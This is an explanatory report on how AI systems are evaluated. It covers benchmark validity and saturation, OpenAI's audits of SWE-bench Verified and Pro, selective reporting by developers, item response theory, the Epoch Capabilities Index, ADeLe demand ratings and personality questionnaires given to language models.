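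Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities in a language model. Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, and the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the same way, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 2 to 16, although they are different traits. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They do show that, across such a varied group of models, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is little evidence of reasoning in particular.

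The scoring method also mattered, sometimes more than the subject. Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared label (reasoning, comprehension or refusal) or a shared format better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers judged by a language model), the regression coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for the label. When they separated only the benchmarks judged by a language model from the rest, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict the correlation. These figures may exaggerate the influence of format, because the benchmarks were not designed to balance subjects across formats. But one multiple-choice refusal benchmark did group with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks that used a judge.

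Desai and colleagues then examined individual benchmarks they suspected were mislabelled. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just be bad at noticing missing information. The ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent announcements of commercial models, yet a developer could raise it by improving a model's reading comprehension without making the model any fairer.

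Some benchmarks passed the same check. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any capability benchmark. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, as expected if some models are more cautious than others. The main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

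### Saturation

Even a valid benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. It is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅, divided it by its standard error, and converted the result *R* to an index *S* between 0 and 1:

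*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE  and  *S* = exp(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap among the top five is small enough to be noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more (high or very high saturation), and 14 of these scored 0.9 or more.

These counts depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of items, *n*, with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best of five chatbots scores 83% on 500 items and the fifth scores 80%. With the ordinary standard error, *R* is 1.2 and *S* is 0.22, which counts as low saturation. With the square root, the 500 items count as only 22, and *S* rises to 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the real *n*, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, though most of the others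 moved only to a neighbouring band. The order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), so the study is better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that included other features. The other was test size. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error.

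Saturation can be good news. If all five triage chatbots got 99% on a valid and varied set of cases, the hospital could reasonably choose the cheapest. Akhtar and colleagues make the same point, and distinguish such mastery from saturation that occurs because a test is too coarse to detect real differences. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise conclude that saturation does not make a benchmark invalid, but weakens any inference from a small difference in scores.

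### What OpenAI found in the SWE-bench tests

Scores can also plateau because the test is flawed. OpenAI had found problems with the original SWE-bench, so in 2024 it had experts check 1,699 of the tasks, with three experts per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers used this version widely. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why.

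OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

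The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, close to what the leading models were already scoring.

Models can get past this limit if their training data included test items or their solutions, a problem called contamination. It is hard to avoid when the items come from public software projects. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes.

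OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how much this had raised their scores. The company stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

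OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had also audited this test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the OpenAI publication to 8 July 2026.

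In this audit, an automated filter screened the whole test and flagged 286 tasks for OpenAI to check. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, and software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken. Many of the faults were familiar. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial repair could pass.

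If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least 10 points on broken tasks. Overly lenient tests explain some of these passes, but the others suggest that models sometimes guessed or remembered requirements they had not been given. Neither the score nor its 57-point rise is a clean measure of programming ability, but it would be just as wrong to dismiss the rise as an artefact.

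OpenAI has an interest in these conclusions because its models compete on both benchmarks, and The Stack notes that OpenAI released a new model in the same week as the second audit. But the first audit describes specific problems and shows the faulty tests, so others can check them. The conclusions are also unflattering to OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified and recommended its successor.

### Which results developers choose to publish

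Benchmarks are useful for comparison only if developers report the same ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the 2025 edition of AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

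Developers also described the same test in different ways. The makers of LiveCodeBench call it a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or AI agent skills, and one company, xAI, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements mainly to tell a story of progress. They studied only announcements, not the longer technical documents where a developer may report many more results, so their figures show how companies advertise models more than how they evaluate them.

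Developers still report results on a wide variety of benchmarks. *SLR-Eval* (2026) examined announcements and technical documents for models that six large developers released in the year to October 2026. In 39 releases, the developers reported results on 26 different public programming benchmarks.

Changes in what developers report can put latecomers at a disadvantage. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Developers of leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report results on either test, so the Indian models cannot be compared with them directly on these tests. Saturation is a likely reason, but a developer may also drop a test because it is expensive to run or because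 another test makes the developer's model look better.

Some developers have gone further than selective reporting. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said the benchmark results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests. They also report that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's results on them. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the research organisation that made the test, kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that it is hard to show that deliberate misconduct is widespread. However, a buyer can't rule out misconduct from the published score alone.

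### Private tests, renewed tests and open data

One way to address contamination is to keep the test items private. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did worse on tests the Center had chosen in advance and kept private. The difference could be due to contamination, the developer reporting its best results, or differences in what the tests cover.

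Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly than public ones, and they advise against relying on secrecy. However, only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the question. Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy works, because private items can stop a model from memorising the answers, but there is no reason to expect them to stop models from getting better at the task.

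A greater drawback is that outsiders can't check a private test. Reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its problems and tests, and a secret benchmark could contain as many faults without anyone knowing. OpenAI nevertheless favours privately written tests, such as its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. This approach also avoids the problems caused by rigid automatic tests, but it takes far more work.

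Another approach is to replace the items regularly. Ulurmak and Kurban give the example of LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. This sacrifices some of the constancy that makes benchmarks useful. If one chatbot was tested on the March edition and another on the September edition, the second may have scored higher because its questions were easier. Baack and colleagues point out that someone has to rerun the older models on the new items to keep the results comparable.

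*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish every item, answer and score along with the average, whenever law and ethics allow. Its OpenEval archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Anyone can use such data to compare two models item by item instead of treating their scores as independent. They can also look for suspicious items. For example, an item that weak models pass and strong models fail may have a wrong answer in the key. However, publishing items makes contamination more likely, which is the reason for keeping them secret. An evaluator could publish items only after retiring them, so that outsiders could check old results while the current test stays private.

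Many criticisms of benchmarks are really about what people conclude from them. A benchmark is still the simplest way to test many systems on the same task, and anyone with the items and access to the models can repeat the test. If one candidate gets 60% of the hospital's 500 cases right and another gets 85%, the gap is about nine standard errors, and a more refined statistical analysis will not reverse the order. The hospital could safely use such a result to draw up a shortlist if the cases and the answer key are sound.

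A combination of benchmarks can also stay useful for longer than any single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2025, combines at least four scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. The strong correlations that Desai and colleagues found among capability tests support such an index, because they suggest that the choice of tests will not greatly change how very different models rank overall. Like an average score, though, the index can hide a weakness on a specific topic, such as children's fevers.

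## Measuring underlying abilities

A benchmark score depends on both the system and the items. If the hospital replaced half of its 500 symptom descriptions with harder ones, every chatbot's score would probably fall, even though no chatbot had changed. Construct-oriented evaluation tries to separate these influences by estimating an ability for each system and a difficulty for each item. An evaluator who knows both can predict how a system will do on items it hasn't been tested on.

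Researchers identify underlying abilities in two ways. Some collect scores from many systems and look for a few hidden abilities that would explain the pattern. Others start from a theory, define the abilities they want to measure, and choose or label test items by how much of each ability they require. Looking for patterns in scores does not require deciding in advance which abilities exist, but researchers must then interpret the abilities they find. Starting from a theory gives each ability a clear meaning, but abilities that the theory treats as separate may not be separate in AI systems.

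### Factor analysis

Factor analysis is the classic method for inferring abilities from a table of test scores. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus error, where the weights are called loadings. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so a reasoning test with a loading of 0.9 and a knowledge test with a loading of 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Researchers look for the smallest number of factors that reproduces the observed correlations reasonably well, then name each factor after the tests with high loadings on it.

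This method has given inconsistent results on language models. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) cites two analyses that used it only months apart. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the choice of models and tests. A sample that ranges from very small to very large models tends to produce a strong general factor, for the same reason that Desai and colleagues found it hard to separate reasoning from knowledge.

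### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) works with individual answers instead of total scores. In its simplest version, each system has one ability, each item has one difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73. On an item of difficulty 2, its chance is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

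The formula can also estimate a system's ability from its score and the difficulty of the questions, which makes it possible to compare systems that took different tests. Suppose one triage chatbot gets 73% of routine cases right, all of difficulty 0, and another gets 50% of hard cases right, all of difficulty 2. Their abilities are 1 and 2, so the second chatbot is better despite its lower score.

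This only works if the difficulties of both sets are on one scale. To put them on one scale, some systems must have answered items from both sets, or the sets must share some items. Otherwise an analyst could add 5 to the second chatbot's ability and to the difficulty of all its items without changing any prediction. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

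A common extension gives each item a second number, its discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. An item with high discrimination separates systems whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above. An ambiguous item, which strong systems fail almost as often as weak ones, has low discrimination. Neither version accounts for guessing, and a system that guesses at random on four-option questions will get a quarter of them right on average.

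### How far DeepSeek was behind

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the simplest IRT model to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models. CAISI (2026) fitted the model to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task.

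DeepSeek V4 scored 800, with a margin of error of 28 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by more than 12, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be about two months.

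The eight-month figure averages very different results. DeepSeek V4 was never more than six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the science and mathematics tests, but it was far behind on three others, scoring 44% against 78% on moving software between programming languages, 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles, and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges. A company that wanted a model for mathematics would have seen almost no lag. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, but a different set of domains would have given a different number of months.

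IRT can also fill gaps in the data. CAISI estimated the 32% hacking result from a subset of the challenges. If the difficulty of each challenge is known from other models' attempts, a model's answers to some of them are enough to estimate how it would do on the rest.

A single ability score implies that models rank in the same order on every kind of task, apart from chance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It fitted one IRT model to all the benchmarks and another to the cybersecurity benchmarks alone. Overall, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cybersecurity it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but it did much worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software engineering test, so no single ranking of the two models fits both results.

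### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, which lets it use published averages when nobody has released the individual answers. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

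They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

This helps with saturation, because easy benchmarks can rank old models, hard ones can rank new models, and models tested on both connect the two groups. But the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated it, because hardly any model had done well on those benchmarks yet.

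Capability scores mean little by themselves. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). To give capability a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two measures. The index can combine many kinds of benchmark because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as time, which also makes it harder to interpret.

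Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture what a model can do, and their prediction errors show where it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They treat this as weak evidence that the companies had optimised for different things. The hospital may find such errors more useful than the index, because it needs to know whether a chatbot is worse at triage than expected from its overall score.

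### Rating what each item demands

Ability and difficulty estimates in item response theory (IRT) depend on which models are in the data. When new models arrive, the analyst has to refit everything, and the estimates for old models may change. Most IRT methods also can't predict success on a new item, such as each new message from a patient, because they estimate an item's difficulty only from systems' attempts at it.

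Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They rated each item in advance by what it demands, then estimated each model's abilities from that model's answers alone.

Zhou and colleagues based their list of demands on 14 capabilities that earlier researchers had assembled from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They adapted seven that apply to text and split some of them to get 11, including logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. They added five areas of knowledge, such as natural sciences and everyday knowledge. Two more scales, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need to finish it. For example, ten simple additions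 are harder to get entirely right than one, but they require no more skill at arithmetic. They separately measured how hard the answer is to guess.

Theories of human ability may not suit machines, because psychologists group abilities largely by which test scores rise and fall together across people, and AI models need not show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues therefore made no assumption about which abilities go together. In the 2025 preprint of their study, they also set aside human constructs such as working memory and processing speed as uninformative about AI. They counted two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other. This keeps the scales meaningful to human readers, but it can't establish that a model has corresponding separate abilities.

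Each of the 18 scales has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or above", and three example items per level. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve an item at level *l*, so almost anyone can solve a level 1 item and about one person in 10,000 can solve a level 5 item. They did not check this against data from people, and one of their examples fits it badly. In the Sally–Anne task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that about one person in 1,000 can solve it, but most children can do so by the age of five or six.

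### A language model as the rater

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, because this required 289,944 judgements. To check the ratings, they drew 50 items for each scale, and three people rated each item independently. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, the raters discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise they took the majority rating.

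GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on the *r*WG index, and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. The index is calculated by dividing the variance of the ratings by the variance that random ratings would have, then subtracting the result from one. By the usual formula, two raters who were always one level apart on a six-level scale would still get 0.83. An average of 0.86 can therefore include frequent disagreements of one level, which is a large error if the hospital needs to tell a level 3 message from a level 4 one.

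All five human raters co-authored the study, so their agreement shows that people who know the rubrics well can apply them consistently, but not whether outsiders can. The results don't depend on GPT-4o, since the open model DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well (0.83) and its ratings gave similarly good predictions. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed less closely (0.74), and its ratings gave somewhat worse predictions.

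The ratings can also help check what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues asked whether each benchmark covers a good range of levels on the abilities it claims to test and makes only low demands on others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. MedCalcBench, for example, claims to test medical calculation, but by their criteria it was sensitive only to attention, meaning the ability to find the relevant details in a long patient note. A hospital that chose a chatbot for its MedCalcBench score might be selecting for careful reading, which is valuable in triage, rather than for medical calculation.

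### From ratings to ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues estimate an ability by plotting a model's success rate against the demand level for that ability. At each level they use only items on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so it should solve about half the items at that level, a larger share of easier items and a smaller share of harder ones.

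The 3,785 items behind this estimate also show how a score differs from an ability. Llama averages 62% on them. Copying the 699 hardest items 500 times each would lower the average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability of 4.3, would stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues built profiles for 15 models. Six were from OpenAI (Babbage-002, Davinci-002, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1), five were Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and four were small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at identifying relevant information and, to the researchers' surprise, at understanding other minds.

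All 15 models are now old, and the scales were already becoming too short for the best of them. The battery has few items at level 5, and o1 and the larger models solved many of these on some scales. Their estimated abilities above 5 come from extending the curve beyond the data. The battery would need harder items to produce informative profiles of newer models.

### Predicting success on a single item

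A model's ability profile can explain why it does well on one test and badly on another. According to Zhou and colleagues, a typical item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2 in quantitative reasoning, 1 in logical reasoning and 0 in inductive reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exceeds all three, with abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2.

Putting these margins into the IRT formula gives a rough prediction, with chances of success of 92%, 96% and 99% for the three abilities. If the item requires all three and each can fail independently, the overall chance of success is the product of these chances, about 88%. The model's actual accuracy on GSM8K was 90.5%.

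OlymMATH Hard is a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4, and sometimes 5. If the demands are 5, 4 and 4, the margins are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which give chances of 38%, 57% and 55%. Their product is 12%, and the actual accuracy was 13.3%. The close match is partly luck, because the same calculation gives 20% if all three demands are 4 and 4% if all are 5. Real curves also differ in steepness, and abilities may compensate for one another. But even this crude method correctly predicts that the model will nearly always pass one mathematics test and nearly always fail another.

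The profile also helps explain why the model scored slightly lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on OlymMATH Easy (59.1% against 61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, which small models tend to lack.

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It takes an item's 18 demand levels and guessability and estimates the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. They trained a separate forest for each of the 15 models and compared the forests with two other predictors. One used averaged numerical codes for the question's words, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained to predict success from the full text.

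They measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and calibration error by the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. On unseen items from familiar tasks, the predictor based on demands had an AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 1 percentage point. The trained Llama model discriminated about equally well, but its calibration error was 4 points.

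The advantage of the demand ratings appeared on less familiar material. When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks from training, the demand-based predictor's AUROC fell only to 0.81, with an average error of 2 points, while the Llama predictor fell to 0.79 and the word-based one to 0.74. When they withheld whole benchmarks, the demand-based predictor fell to 0.75, with an error of 4 points, and the other two fell much further. Predicting from a model's average score, the usual method, gives an AUROC of 0.5 because it assigns every item the same chance of success.

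An AUROC of 0.75 means that the predictor ranks one in four success–failure pairs the wrong way round. That would be good enough to decide which messages a nurse should check first, but not to leave the rest unchecked. The hospital's messages would probably also be harder to predict than the withheld benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used only self-contained questions with objective answers, then removed about 12% of those because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. The 20 benchmarks came from only nine papers, and several are similar examinations, such as the SAT and LSAT, so the training data could include benchmarks much like a withheld one.

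### Adding propensities

ADeLe has no scale for propensities such as caution, and ordinary IRT can't represent them, because in IRT more of a trait always helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADeLe, replaced the single difficulty with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. With σ(*x*) short for 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), the chance that a system with propensity *θ* succeeds is

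P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

where *a* sets how sharply success falls at the limits, and *A* makes the peak equal to 1. In their example of the three gambles, the limits for risk aversion are −3 and 1. A system near −1 chooses well, and one at either limit succeeds about half the time. If *u* is infinite, too much of the trait never hurts, and the formula turns back into ordinary IRT.

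Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each, so that a failure would reflect a propensity and not a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 rated the limits for each question. The researchers then instructed the models to lean one way or the other, at seven strengths. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured propensity had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instruction. The correlation was lower in other cases, such as 0.12 for one model told to be introverted or extraverted.

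Adding propensities improved predictions only slightly. On six existing benchmarks from the ADeLe collection, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues compared predictors that used ability demands alone with predictors that also used propensities. When they withheld a whole benchmark, including propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved predictions for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks that were not withheld, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The benchmarks were mostly examinations and reasoning puzzles, where propensities matter little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long or social tasks, and triage would be a good task for testing this.

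### Personality tests

Many researchers have given models questionnaires designed for people, which is much easier. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a serious problem with the results. They gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people.

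The inventory contains items worded in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both may simply tend to agree, whatever the question. Meyer and colleagues used this to separate the trait from the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, let *F* be the average answer to items worded towards the trait and *R* the average answer to items worded against it. Then

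trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2  and  bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

A person with averages of 4 and 2 on the two kinds of item has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model with averages of 4 and 4 has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only the first kind of item would give both a neuroticism score of 4.

*F* and *R* should be negatively correlated if traits account for most of the differences between respondents, and positively correlated if bias does. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Under Meyer and colleagues' statistical model, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + correlation) / 2, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, the share was 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models.

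Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking, and found that the consistency of models' answers depended almost entirely on how many items ran in the opposite direction. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96 when few or no items did, but the consistency disappeared when the directions were balanced. This shows why earlier researchers were misled when they took consistent answers as a sign that the questionnaires worked.

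The percentages describe differences between models, so models could still have stable tendencies. If every developer trained its model to be equally agreeable, the models would hardly differ in agreeableness, and bias would account for most of the remaining variation. However, the models' scores clustered around the midpoint on all five traits, which is hard to reconcile with a strong shared personality. The ten commercial models had about half the bias of the open ones, but still more than the average person.

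Replacing questionnaires with choices doesn't remove response bias. Meyer and colleagues found more bias in the risk measures than in the personality inventory. A model that tends to pick option B will look reckless if B is always the gamble, so a test of a chatbot's caution needs to vary which option is the cautious one.

### What would show that an ability is real

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to observable behaviour and to other constructs. Human anxiety has a fairly rich network, including sweating palms, friends' ratings and avoidance of exams, but the network for a language model's personality is very thin. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' descriptions of their own traits only weakly matched their behaviour.

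The abilities ADeLe measures have more support. Scores on them predict success on unfamiliar tasks, knowledge scores rise with a model's size, and reasoning scores rise with training in reasoning. Training in reasoning also raises scores for understanding other minds, which is harder to interpret. The training may improve social understanding, or the items meant to test it may be logic puzzles about people. Items that require social understanding but very little logic would help decide between these explanations.

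Abilities are also hard to measure because they are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, the claim that a chatbot can recognise meningitis covers messages it has never received. Test results support that claim only together with a hypothesis about which conditions affect the chatbot's performance. For example, if a chatbot misses meningitis only in misspelt messages, the cause may be the spelling rather than a lack of medical ability.

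Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, but they rated existing items instead of altering them. In their collection, items that demand more abstraction usually demand more logical reasoning too, with a correlation above 0.8. When a model fails an item that is high in both, either demand could be responsible. To find out which, an evaluator would have to raise one demand and keep the rest of the item the same.

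## Exploratory experiments on how models behave

Exploratory evaluation, which changes one feature of a task at a time, usually starts when somebody notices something odd. Suppose a nurse sees the triage chatbot tell a man having a heart attack to manage at home, after he described "a tight band round my ribs" without mentioning chest pain. She suspects that the chatbot reacts to the words "chest pain" and gives little weight to the rest of the message.

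To test this, the hospital could write two messages about each of 100 heart attacks, one with the phrase and one without. If the chatbot recommends an ambulance for 95 of the messages with the phrase and 60 of those without, the wording matters. But the messages without the phrase may be vaguer, and a doctor might hesitate over them too. So the hospital would add messages in which the phrase is harmless, for example from someone who had chest pain years ago and now has a splinter. A chatbot that merely reacts to the phrase would recommend an ambulance for the splinter, while one that was only confused by vague descriptions would not.

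A benchmark would average the chatbot's scores on the two versions of the heart attack cases and compare the result, 77.5%, with other chatbots' scores. The nurse's hypothesis is about the 35-point gap between the versions. Burden and colleagues write that in exploratory work, a score matters only if it supports or undermines the hypothesis. The experiment also needs no theory of clinical judgement or scale for measuring it, so researchers can study a behaviour before anyone has named it.

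### Competence and performance

Behaviour has long misled psychologists who study animals and infants. In the early 1900s, a German horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been relying on the questioner's small, unintended movements to know when to stop. In her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Melanie Mitchell argued that AI researchers have neglected the experimental methods that grew out of such cases. A language model might similarly rely on a telltale word in the question or a copy of the answer in its training data.

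Hans performed well without the competence people credited him with. Infants often have the opposite problem. A baby may know where a toy is but be unable to reach for it, so researchers often record where babies look instead. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that language models can also fail a task because of its side demands. A model asked whether a sentence is grammatical has to understand the question as well as the sentence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests measuring a model's competence by the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and treating its answers to questions as performance.

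The same paper quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who rejects the distinction for machines. He argues that language models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, so any failure shows a lack of competence. His view guards against excusing every failure by blaming the test. But researchers can often check such an excuse by removing the side demand they blame and seeing whether the model then succeeds.

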